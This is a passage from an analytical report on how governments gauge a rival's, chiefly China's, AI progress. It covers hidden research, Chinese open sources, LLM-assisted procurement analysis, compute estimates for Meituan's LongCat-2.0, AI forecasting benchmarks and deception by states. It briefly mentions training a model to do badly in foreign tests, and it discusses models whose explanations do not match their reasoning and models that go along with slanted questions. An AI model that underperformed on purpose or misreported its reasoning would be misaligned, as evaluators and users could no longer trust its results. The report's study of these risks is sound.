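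Dividing a project so that each team sees only its own part protects more than a ban on publishing papers does, but it slows the work. Researchers who don't know what their colleagues are doing will repeat failed experiments and miss chances to combine ideas, so a company that already has the best methods loses some of its lead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) still listed how to secure algorithmic secrets as an open research question. Even DeepSeek, a small company whose founder prizes trust, could not keep the minutes of a four-hour investor meeting off the internet. According to ChinaTalk, the founder paused a funding round in anger.

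AI-run research could make small teams practical. Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, and a METR researcher inferred from this figure in METR's *Notes* that the company's coding agents more than double an individual researcher's output. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI says its agents independently completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and that its coding agent Codex contributed to its pretraining research. If 30 people with agents can do the work of several hundred, a government could run an advanced project with few potential informants, without a wave of hiring or telling most of the laboratory. Scher adds that AI researchers are much harder to detect than human ones, because a developer can copy them at will.

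AI agents can also make algorithmic advances harder to keep secret. They log nearly everything they do, so a thief could steal an almost complete record of the research at once. They also need chips to run on, and a rival with similar agents will rediscover methods faster.

Faster algorithmic progress would also make a short-lived secret more valuable. If AI doubled the pace, so that the compute required fell 36-fold a year, a three-month lead would be equivalent to having 2.4 times as much compute, instead of 1.6 times. A government that learned of an advance six months late would have underestimated its rival's effective compute by a factor of six.

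## Can language models read a rival's technical sources well enough?

A developer that hides its training methods still has to recruit, buy equipment, raise money and impress customers, and each of these activities leaves documents behind. In China most of those documents are in Chinese, which few foreign analysts read well. Hannas, Chang and colleagues wrote in *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that frustrated analysts call the script "soft encryption". Language models now translate Chinese in seconds, so the harder work is finding the documents that matter and getting their numbers, qualifications and technical meaning right.

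| Source | What it can reveal | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Technical papers | Methods, hardware, who works with whom | Companies leave out what gives them an advantage |
| Patents | Designs a company wants to protect | They appear long after the work, and many never become products |
| Procurement notices | What a public body wants, the price and the seller | Secret purchases are missing |
| Job advertisements | Skills, software and chips a team uses | They may describe hopes rather than current work |
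| Company reports | Spending, revenue, sometimes chips sold | Many developers don't have to publish them |
| Local government plans | Data centre sites, subsidies and targets | Officials announce more than they build |
| Social media | Rumours, complaints and early tests by users | Posts are anonymous and easy to fake |

Social media can provide useful evidence. In late April 2026, a free, anonymous model called Owl Alpha appeared on the marketplace OpenRouter. Reddit users compared its answers and response times with those of a preview from Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, and concluded that the two were the same model. Nugraha (2026), in *LongCat 2.0*, also found that an example in Meituan's documentation has the model calling itself "OWL". Owl Alpha disappeared on 30 June, the day Meituan launched LongCat-2.0. Meituan has never confirmed the connection.

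Some Chinese sources have become harder to reach from abroad. In 2023 CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic papers, suspended many foreign universities' access to theses, conference papers and some other collections. Procurement notices can also disappear. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) analysed more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. Because these notices are sensitive and no longer online, the paper doesn't cite them individually, so other researchers can't look them up. Analysts who want checkable evidence have to save each document when they first see it. Lost access can also distort trends, since a fall in the number of notices may mean that the PLA is buying less AI or only that it is publishing less.

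### The keyword watchboard

Hannas and colleagues built a prototype "watchboard", a system of alerts for Chinese work towards general AI, by which they meant broadly capable AI that works autonomously in unfamiliar situations. They began with about 30 organisations in machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. They then added speakers at conferences on general AI since 2009, staff of brain-inspired AI institutes, and authors found in CNKI, a Chinese academic database.

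They then drew up lists of general signs of progress, potentially dangerous research areas, and Chinese and English keywords. They expected to keep 100 to 200 keywords, including the names of selected scientists. Programs searched for the keywords in the project's own database, in a large collection of Chinese and Western papers, and on the internet. Each match produced an alert for a person to assess.

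The method had some success with Xiamen University. A 2017 survey of general AI projects had dropped the university, whose best-known project had ended years earlier. In 2021 Hannas and colleagues found a revived AI institute there, along with 93 papers that Xiamen researchers had written with Tencent. They concluded that the university was moving back towards general AI, though they did not find an especially active programme.

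Researchers who had followed Chinese AI for years were surprised by Wuhan's prominence when they counted AI papers in the Chinese database CNKI by institution. Wuhan University's School of Information Management ranked second in 2020, with 1,249 papers, and had ranked first in 2015. Grant records had given them one earlier clue: a brain-mapping project linked to another Wuhan university had won $10.2 million, about 87 times the average for related projects in 2018. Counting papers and ranking grants by size require no understanding of the research, but can reveal gaps in experts' knowledge.

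A keyword list also reflects its authors' assumptions about where progress will come from. Two of the watchboard's three fields concerned the brain, while the biggest advances since 2022 have come from large language models. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist until 2023, so no 2022 list of names could have included them. A language model can search for a description instead of a fixed phrase, so it depends less on such lists, although somebody still has to write the description.

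Since 1958, China has run a network to collect open-source intelligence on foreign science and technology, mainly from the United States. Hannas and colleagues judged it roughly 100 to 1,000 times larger than the American effort, but this is a loose figure, and they were arguing for more American monitoring. They say the network mostly looks for technology worth acquiring and does less to warn of foreign advances. Its size is therefore weak evidence that Beijing has good estimates of American frontier models.

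### Language models and military procurement

CSET's studies of PLA purchases show how language models changed this work. For CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, published in 2021, researchers analysed 343 AI-related contracts from a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, assembled 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, using a language model for part of the reading:

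1. A list of Chinese keywords picked out notices that might concern AI.
2. A longer list, applied to the project titles, labelled each notice as related to AI or not.
3. OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 mini labelled the same notice using a written definition.
4. Where the two labels agreed, the researchers accepted them. Where they differed, a person read the notice and decided.
5. The model extracted the title, price, winner and other bids, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

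Having a person read only the notices on which the keywords and the model disagree saves a lot of reading. If each mislabels 10% of notices and their errors are independent, the person reads 18% of the notices, and only 1% keep a wrong label that nobody has checked. More errors go unchecked if the same words cause both to mislabel a notice. The title keywords included "data", "server" and "analysis", and the model's definition covered any hardware that might enable AI, so both tended to apply a broad definition of what counts.

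Counts from different studies are hard to compare. For *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), the data company Datenna searched a collection of more than 850,000 records for two Chinese words that it translates as "smart" and "intelligence", and flagged only 1,617 tenders since 2020.

Identifying the sellers took more research. McFaul and colleagues found 439 organisations that had won at least two contracts, or 338 once they credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations. Nearly three quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership. A model could repeat that work quickly, but it couldn't discover an owner that a company had concealed. A model could also have caught a mistake in the reported growth of award notices between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues reported a 16% rise, but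 their own counts, 1,039 and 1,249, give 20%.

Probasco and colleagues used a language model to translate more than 9,000 documents and extract the main details. They read a large subset themselves and compared the translations with the Chinese originals. Many of the PLA's requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggested experiments rather than major weapons programmes. Some sought software to do work like that of Western analysts, collecting news, social media and business data to forecast world events and technological developments.

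A procurement request shows what an officer wanted, and an award shows who agreed to supply it. Neither shows that the system worked or gives much information about the best models inside Chinese laboratories. Research based on these documents can still influence policy quickly. In April 2026, two months after the study of requests, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* drew on CSET's own procurement research.

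### Search and translation

Comparing translations with the originals is good practice, but CSET's approach doesn't produce a score an agency could use to choose between models. Web search is easier to score. Nugraha reproduced Meituan's results for five models on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, and RWSearch, Meituan's own search test.

| Model | BrowseComp | RWSearch |
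|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 77.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 79.9% | 78.8% |

Most of the competitors' scores came from their own developers, so test conditions varied between models. BrowseComp is in English, so it is only indirect evidence about Chinese search, where much of the useful material is inside apps or behind logins.

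Scores of around 80% are good enough to save an analyst days of searching, but they are less reassuring when a conclusion depends on many separate facts. A model with an independent 85% chance of finding each of ten facts will find all ten only about 20% of the time. The tests also consist of questions that somebody has already thought of, so they don't measure whether a model can find things analysts haven't thought to ask about, such as the School of Information Management in Wuhan in CSET's case.

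To test a model's translation, an agency could have experts translate a few hundred documents and score the model against their translations, with separate scores for numbers, units, technical terms and qualifications. An overall fluency score could hide the errors that matter most. For example, Chinese plans often use the word 力争, "to strive for", before a target. A translation that turns "strive to build 10,000 servers" into "will build 10,000 servers" reads well but overstates the commitment.

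### Estimating the compute behind LongCat

Meituan's launch of LongCat-2.0 shows how much an analyst can learn from a few published numbers. The model card, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, lists 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active for each token, and more than 35 trillion tokens of training data. A model of this kind, called a mixture of experts, divides its parameters into groups and uses only a few of the groups at a time. A standard approximation puts training at six operations per active parameter per token:

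6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham published this estimate and warned that it is accurate only to within an order of magnitude, because the formula leaves out several kinds of work. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.4 × 10²⁶, which is about 33 times too high. The estimate also covers only the final training run, which they reckon may account for a fifth or less of the compute in a whole development programme.

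To convert operations into days, they had to assume how fast the chips ran in practice. They used 30% of peak speed, which Huawei had reported for a different training run on about 6,000 chips, and assumed that the cluster made progress 40% to 75% of the time. Their central estimate was 1.7 million accelerator-days (one chip working for one day), or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. The assumption about productive time alone can change the estimate by a factor of almost two.

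The same calculation can reveal an error. An early version of the model card gives the training time as "millions of accelerator-hours", while the version Nugraha quotes has "accelerator-days". Days are much more plausible, because finishing in 5 million accelerator-hours would have required each chip to sustain about 560 trillion operations a second, more than half of an H100's peak 16-bit speed.

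The method is weaker when a developer publishes less. Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used to train Kimi K3, so Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assumed the same amount as LongCat, 35 trillion tokens, and estimated that training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If Moonshot used half as much data, the true number would be half as large.

### Which chips did Meituan use?

Meituan did not name the maker of its chips. According to Nugraha, Meituan mentioned "over 50K AI ASICs" (chips designed for AI work) in its launch post and said that each has significantly less memory than an Nvidia H800, which has 80 gigabytes. TechRadar, a technology news site, reported that memory had been the main bottleneck.

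Tech Buzz China and Cunningham were too firm in concluding that the remark rules out Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and points to the older 910B, or something similar, with 64. A 910C consists of two dies in one package, and *StrataCL* (2026), a technical paper about communication between such chips, reports that each die has its own 64 gigabytes. If Meituan's engineers counted each die as a device, their remark also fits the 910C. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* notes that outsiders had identified the 910C partly from a figure of 64 gigabytes per die.

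The cluster's layout also suggests that Meituan used the 910C. Meituan grouped its chips into "superpods" of up to 48 machines, and *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a Huawei system with 48 servers, each containing eight 910Cs. The chips could still have come from another Chinese company.

Estimates of China's compute depend partly on whether Meituan was counting complete 910C chips or dies. At 0.76 H100e per chip, 50,000 chips equal about 38,000 H100e. If Meituan was counting dies, it had 25,000 chips, equal to about 19,000 H100e.

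The launch post also refers to "tens of thousands" of superpods, which can't be right. Even 10,000 full superpods with eight chips per machine would contain 3.84 million chips, nearly five times as many as Huawei made in 2025.

A current language model could find these documents, extract the figures, do the arithmetic and point out that the two sentences conflict. It might also have found the *StrataCL* paper before a human expert did. An expert helps most when the documents don't contain the answer. Someone who has trained models on Huawei chips might know how Huawei's software counts a device, or whether 30% of peak speed is realistic for a run of this size.

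### Errors that survive translation

Reports about LongCat also show how mistakes spread. An English digest of Machine Heart's Chinese article *Beyond DeepSeek V4* (2026) puts the cluster at 5 to 6 million chips, while XYZ Labs found Chinese reports of 50,000 to 60,000. The likely cause is a mistranslation of 万 (ten thousand), which turned "5–6万" into "5–6 million". The digest also dates DeepSeek's V4 preview to June instead of April. It is unclear whether a person or a program wrote the digest. An analyst who knew Huawei's annual output would reject the chip count at once but might easily miss the wrong month.

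Missing caveats are harder to notice. The digest states that DeepSeek trained V4 entirely on Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham found that Huawei had not specified which stage of training used its hardware, and that the evidence did not show that DeepSeek had used that hardware for the initial, most expensive stage. A government that relied on the digest would conclude, before the evidence supported it, that Chinese developers no longer depended on Nvidia.

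Repeated summaries can also make one claim look like two. XYZ Labs credits Meituan with cutting daily failures by more than 70% and raising its chips' utilisation 1.5 times. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham attribute nearly identical figures to Huawei, and note that Huawei gave no baseline for either figure. A model that combined the two accounts might count them as separate successes, though both may well come from the same source.

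Meituan advertised that LongCat could handle a million tokens of text at once, but Nugraha found that the published configuration file capped it at 262,144. A language model could make that comparison without help. But outsiders can't check Meituan's statement that training finished without any rollbacks, because the company did not publish its failure rate, the length of the run or the time it lost to recovery. A summary should attribute such a statement to Meituan instead of presenting it as fact.

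Language models also sometimes invent references, or cite a real document that doesn't support the claim. An agency can require the model to quote the exact Chinese sentence behind each claim, then have a simple program search for it in a saved copy of the document. This catches invented quotations, but not genuine sentences that the model has misunderstood or documents that the rival planted.

### Judging which research matters

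The hardest part of reading a rival's papers may be deciding which ones deserve an expert's time. Baig, Joren and Benton tested a related skill in *TASTE* (2026), using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts about which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about plus or minus ten percentage points, so the model may have done little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

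The proposals were in English and described research that nobody had yet done. An analyst usually judges a finished paper, whose results may make its importance clearer. But the analyst may know less about the field than the experts in the study, and a rival may leave out the most important details.

Even so, the difference between 60% and 77% could matter a great deal. Suppose those rates applied to telling important papers from unimportant ones, and an analyst had time to read only the top tenth of a ranked list. If the scores for both kinds of paper follow bell curves of the same width, the analyst would find about 18% of the important papers using the model's list and about 41% using an expert's, compared with 10% by choosing papers at random. An agency that uses a model to rank papers should therefore have experts read a random sample of the low-ranked ones to estimate how many important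 papers the model is missing.

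## Does AI improve the judgement drawn from all the evidence?

A government that has counted a rival's chips, photographed its data centres and translated its papers still has to decide what the evidence means as a whole. *AI and expertise*, an article on the CIA's website by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, divides intelligence work into sensing the world and making sense of it. AI clearly speeds up the sensing, but whether it makes the resulting judgements more accurate is much less certain.

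In a hypothetical case, an informant says that a Chinese laboratory is training a secret model for the army. Satellite pictures show a new substation beside a data centre, and the laboratory's researchers have stopped publishing. An analyst would start by asking how the informant knows, since someone who worked on the training run is a better source than someone who heard about it from others.

The analyst then lists other explanations, such as a commercial expansion, and asks how well each one fits each piece of evidence. Intelligence services call this the analysis of competing hypotheses. The substation is about equally likely under both explanations, so even a clear photograph of it hardly helps the analyst choose between them. An order for military communications equipment would help much more. Finally, the analyst estimates the probability of a secret project and lists developments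 that would change that estimate, such as the delivery of 50,000 chips to an unnamed buyer, so that the agency can watch for them and warn of change.

A language model can help list the possible explanations. *Before the Action* (2026) tested 15 models on 988 cases of this kind of work and let them choose from 12 structured techniques, including competing hypotheses. A longer list makes the analyst less likely to overlook the right explanation, but somebody still has to judge how probable each one is.

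### Sorting intercepted communications

An agency can record far more conversations than its linguists can hear. If it collects 10,000 hours of Chinese speech a day and has 200 linguists who can each listen to five hours, they will hear a tenth of it. Software can transcribe all of it, and a language model can translate the transcripts and put the most relevant ones first. Analysts can also search old transcripts for a name they have just learned, which they can't do with untranscribed recordings.

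Transcription errors can be serious, however. If software gets 95% of words right and its errors are independent, it will get every word of a 12-word sentence right only 54% of the time. It is most likely to get code names and engineers' slang wrong, which may be what the analyst most needs, and a missed "not" reverses the meaning. A linguist should therefore listen to the original recording of any passage that would change a judgement. AI also can't sort messages that the agency failed to intercept or decrypt.

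The NSA, which collects American signals intelligence, wants AI to help its analysts sift large stores of data (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Its cybersecurity chief said that tasks that take days or weeks would be done "much faster", but a faster search doesn't necessarily lead to a more accurate estimate.

### What agencies have announced

The CIA has said more publicly about its use of AI than other agencies have. GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported on an April speech by its deputy director, Michael Ellis. He said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The planned "coworkers" will help analysts draft key judgements, edit their text and compare it with the agency's standards. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within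 a decade. Ellis also said the CIA had doubled its reporting on foreign technology, but the number of reports doesn't measure their accuracy.

CIA director Ratcliffe (2026) said in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* that the agency had made nearly 400 technology purchases in six months. A single purchase and its security review used to take three years or more. He promised to take "smart risks" with AI and said only people could decide which path to follow.

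Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, said in 2021 that AI would help its analysts manage growing volumes of data and make better and faster decisions. Harvard's Belfer Center (2024) reported that China's intelligence services were already using AI to identify foreign intelligence officers. The Chinese military's requests for forecasting software suggest similar ambitions.

These are descriptions of tools and plans, and none includes a measured effect on accuracy. IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, promised independent testing for *REASON*, a programme it opened to bidders in 2023. *REASON* is meant to work like a grammar checker, pointing out evidence that an analyst has missed and weak reasoning in a draft. Its public page gives no test results. The agencies may have good measurements in classified files, but the public evidence on how AI affects classified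 analysis is thin, so outsiders have to rely on experiments with public questions.

### Models against expert forecasters

Forecasting tournaments are the best test of whether AI can assign good probabilities to events, because the outcomes eventually become known. Many use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

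ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41), and the same was true of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. In preliminary results, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on questions generated from statistical series, such as economic data.

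This came a little sooner than expected. An earlier article, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had measured a gap of 0.017 Brier points and projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing new AI systems with predictions superforecasters had made in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute itself says its statistical adjustment grows less reliable over time. A tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem, because people and bots answered the same 99 questions over the same months in early 2026. On a scale where zero is a tie, the ten best bots together scored −1.25 against ten professionals, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second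 quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03.

Nine of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. But the best of Metaculus's own bots ran on GPT-5.1, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, so today's bots are probably better. The two tournaments have different weaknesses but similar results, which makes the case for rough parity on public questions fairly convincing.

A more serious doubt is that a system can score well by staying close to the market price, which ForecastBench gives forecasters for questions that come from prediction markets. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined all 527 forecasters tested by August and found that none reliably beat that price, while 442 did worse. An analyst who wants to know whether China has a secret training project has no market price to copy. Scores on the questions drawn from statistical series are better evidence for intelligence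 work, and those questions resemble some of its simpler ones, such as how many servers Malaysia will export next quarter.

Tests on past events are weaker evidence because a search tool can accidentally find the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on questions that had already been resolved. The system's developers found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results. They also tested it on 64 live markets, which they said were too few to distinguish its accuracy from that of the market consensus.

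Average scores are also a poor measure of whether a forecaster warns of surprises. Suppose a rival makes an unexpected leap in one quarter out of fifty. A forecaster who puts the chance at 2% every quarter never gives a warning, yet gets an excellent Brier score of about 0.02. Metaculus tells its bots in their prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. That is sound advice for winning a tournament, but an agency would also want to know how far a system's probability rose before past surprises, and how often it rose when no surprise followed.

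### People forecasting with AI help

Agencies say that people will remain in charge, so the accuracy of people working with AI matters more to them than the accuracy of AI alone. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. One group's assistant followed the methods of superforecasters. Another group's was designed to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar events happen). A control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions.

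Schoenegger's team found that both of the more capable assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group. Surprisingly, even the badly designed one helped. Perhaps talking to a capable model made people think harder, whatever its advice. The study used only six questions, so the choice of questions may also have greatly affected the result.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a smaller, more recent trial with less encouraging results. Ming recruited 78 people in Berkeley, put them in teams of three and gave each team ten questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Only some teams had AI, and Ming afterwards sorted the AI users by how they had worked. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always saying 50% would score 25.

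| Forecaster | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | – | 3.5 |
| Person who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 5.5 |
| Person who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Person without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Person who used AI to check an earlier guess | 9 | 31.7 |

The average for all 42 people with AI works out at about 13.5, slightly better than for people without AI and far worse than for the models alone. Those who used AI to check a guess would have done better by saying 50% every time, so they must have become badly overconfident.

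Ming calls the study a pilot, and two of its groups have only nine people. The study also can't show that reasoning back and forth caused the good results, because the people who did this were more curious and more open to being wrong, and might have forecast better anyway. Still, many busy analysts would probably use a chatbot to check their own guesses.

People also have trouble telling when to trust the model. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers showed people a model's leading answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. People adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answer. An agency could similarly ask an analyst to judge an informant's reliability before showing them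 the model's overall probability.

### Tests closer to intelligence work

Intelligence analysts have to explain where a judgement comes from and how far to trust it, while forecasters only have to be right. With support from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, John Borek and Seth Marcotte scored work by Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on the office's scale and compared it with human analysts' work. According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models did best at considering alternatives, explaining implications and arguing clearly. They struggled to describe the quality of sources, to express uncertainty, and to separate facts from assumptions and judgements.

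Other tests fit this pattern. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College* describes a mock oral examination held in February 2026. All four models passed without the course materials, answering questions on subjects such as allied strategy. Passing shows that a model can discuss strategy well, but an intelligence agency cares more about whether its facts are right. The University of Virginia's *Testing Time* assessed how well 13 models reason about data that change over time, and many had difficulty. That weakness would affect warning, which depends on noticing when a trend has broken. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) measures which diplomatic choices models prefer, and a model with moderate preferences could still misjudge what chips a rival has.

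How well AI performs depends heavily on how realistic the test is. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies. In one, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 91% of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity correctly, compared with 72% for human experts. In another, which copied an analyst's working day, no model described complex attackers well enough to satisfy analysts. Only one of the systems built for open-source intelligence had been tested for how often it invented statements, and the rate was 4% under favourable conditions.

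Many of these results are already old. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) found that three models were inconsistent and overconfident on 350 threat reports, and newer models would very likely do better. Palmieri and colleagues' finding that researchers have seldom studied verification and decision support is more durable, because better models don't by themselves produce that research.

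### When two reports are really one

Poor handling of sources can lead to large errors in probability. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update on a new report:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A report's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the report is if the secret project exists than if it doesn't. Suppose an analyst starts with a probability of 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and receives two reports that would each double the odds on their own because they have a likelihood ratio of 2. If the reports are independent, the odds become 4 to 9, or about 31%. If both repeat the same informant, the second adds nothing, so the odds are 2 to 9, or about 18%.

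The error grows quickly as more copies arrive. In every row below, all the reports come from one informant and the correct answer is 18%.

| Copies counted as independent | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| 5 | 32 to 9 | 78% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 9 | 99% |

AI can make this mistake more common because it can find ten versions of a story within a minute, in several languages, and summarise them as "widely reported". Someone who read all ten might notice that they share an odd phrase or the same wrong date. Translation and paraphrase remove such clues, and websites that use language models to rewrite each other's stories produce more copies. Secrecy adds to the problem inside government, because two agencies that hide their informants' names may be quoting the same person without knowing it.

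Often an analyst can't tell whether a second report is a copy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that its author would repeat the first report whatever the truth. Otherwise, the author would independently report a project 40% of the time if it exists and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio of the second report is then

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 1.17.

That raises the probability only from 18% to about 21%. Even a moderate suspicion of copying should remove most of a second report's weight.

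AI can also help to fix the problem. An agency could have a model trace each claim to its earliest known source, group the reports that share an origin, and count each group once. This means comparing dates, figures and shared mistakes across thousands of documents, which is tedious for people. The analyst should still check how the model formed the groups, because treating two independent reports as one would leave the estimate at 18% when it should be 31%.

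### Agreement, shared errors and unclear reasoning

A model's answers may also repeat what analysts already believe. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models and found that those most likely to reach the right conclusion from a neutral question were often the ones whose conclusions changed most easily when the question was slanted. An official who asks why China can't catch up may therefore get a strong argument for a wrong conclusion, and buying the most capable model won't necessarily prevent this.

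The analyst can leave their own view out of the question, or ask it twice with opposite slants. If the model's estimate moves from 20% to 60%, it deserves little weight. Ming's results suggest that writing down an estimate before consulting the model, as many people would advise, isn't enough. The people who began with a guess and used AI to check it did worst. They might have done better by asking the model for the best evidence against their guess.

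Asking several models helps less than it seems to, because developers train them on much of the same text and they tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ, averaging n models reduces the typical error to

√(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

of a single model's. With ten models and a correlation of 0.6, the error falls by only 20%, and even an unlimited number of models would reduce it by just 23%. Ten independent models would reduce it by 68%.

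Experiments support combining different models. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), three different models became more accurate after reviewing each other's forecasts, while three copies of the same model did not. Metaculus found that teams of two to ten good bots did about equally well and that adding dozens of weaker ones made the results worse. Adding a Chinese open-weight model might be useful for estimating China's AI progress, though its training could bias its answers about China.

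Unclear reasoning is harder to deal with. American intelligence standards require analysts to be objective and to show which sources support a judgement. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence unit asks how to verify that a model's summaries meet these standards. A model can write a tidy explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. One practical test is to remove the evidence the model called decisive and run the model again. If the explanation cites the informant's report as decisive, but the model gives the same probability without that report, the explanation is wrong.

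All these checks need analysts who can do the work themselves. Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, advised the US Air Force to plan for the loss of these skills as AI takes over more of the work. An agency could have analysts answer a random tenth of questions without AI. That would keep them in practice and, once the correct answers were known, show whether AI had made the agency's judgements more accurate.

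## Can the rival mislead the analysts?

A state that knows foreigners are counting its chips and testing its models may try to mislead them. Intelligence services call this denial (hiding true signs) and deception (producing false ones). A state can use either to look weaker or stronger than it is.

| | To look weaker | To look stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Hide true signs | Keep the best model inside the laboratory | Keep quiet about failed training runs |
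| Produce false signs | Train a model to do badly in foreign tests | Announce a cluster of chips that doesn't exist |

DeepSeek may have both hidden evidence about its chips and made a false claim about them. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that the company had trained its next model, probably V4, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and would remove the technical signs of this, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). Virginia Business added that the official expected DeepSeek to claim it had used Huawei's chips, which would make Huawei look stronger and smuggling look less important. In Deccan Herald's version of the story, the official declined to explain how the government knew. By May, JPMorganChase was describing V4 as "reportedly trained on Huawei's chips". The official may have been wrong, the predicted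 false claim may have spread, or DeepSeek may have used both makers' chips at different stages.

### Who gains from a false picture

A state that wants to deter an attack or win concessions gains by looking strong. One that fears export controls, sabotage or a surge in its rival's spending gains by looking weak. A strong state can have both motives at once. Slantchev (2009), in *Feigning Weakness*, modelled a crisis in which a challenger makes a demand and a defender who refuses it must decide whether to make extra preparations for war. The defender doesn't know how strong the challenger is, and prepares if

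probability that the challenger is strong > (c − w) ÷ (s − w).

Here c is the cost of preparing, and s and w are the amounts by which preparing lowers a strong and a weak challenger's chance of winning. If s is 20 percentage points, w is 5, and c is equivalent to a 10-point reduction, the defender prepares only if it thinks the probability of a strong challenger is above a third.

A strong challenger therefore sometimes makes the same modest demand as a weak one. It gives up a better deal so that its enemy will be unprepared if war comes, as China arguably did before secretly entering the Korean War. The same reasoning applies to export controls. A state with a strong hidden AI programme gains if its rival underestimates the programme enough not to impose them, so a lack of boasting is poor evidence of weakness.

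*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2019) describes a similar trade-off in peacetime. Revealing a secret capability can bring political advantage but may make it less effective in war. States are more likely to reveal it when they doubt the adversary could counter it. A government might therefore show off a large data centre, which stays useful after foreigners have seen it, and hide its knowledge of software flaws, which the victims would fix if they learned of them. According to Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, China and Russia disclose advanced capabilities selectively, partly to make rivals revise their military assessments.

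Companies may also want to look strong to some people and weak to others. A Chinese start-up raising money wants investors to overrate its model, but if it uses smuggled chips, it wants Washington to underrate its hardware. In June 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the Communist Party's newspaper that the United States was overstating Huawei's successes, and suggested that its chips were a generation behind American ones, according to Fortune (2025). Ren had reason to hope that a less alarming Huawei would attract fewer restrictions, so his remarks are less credible than a seller's criticism of its own products usually is.

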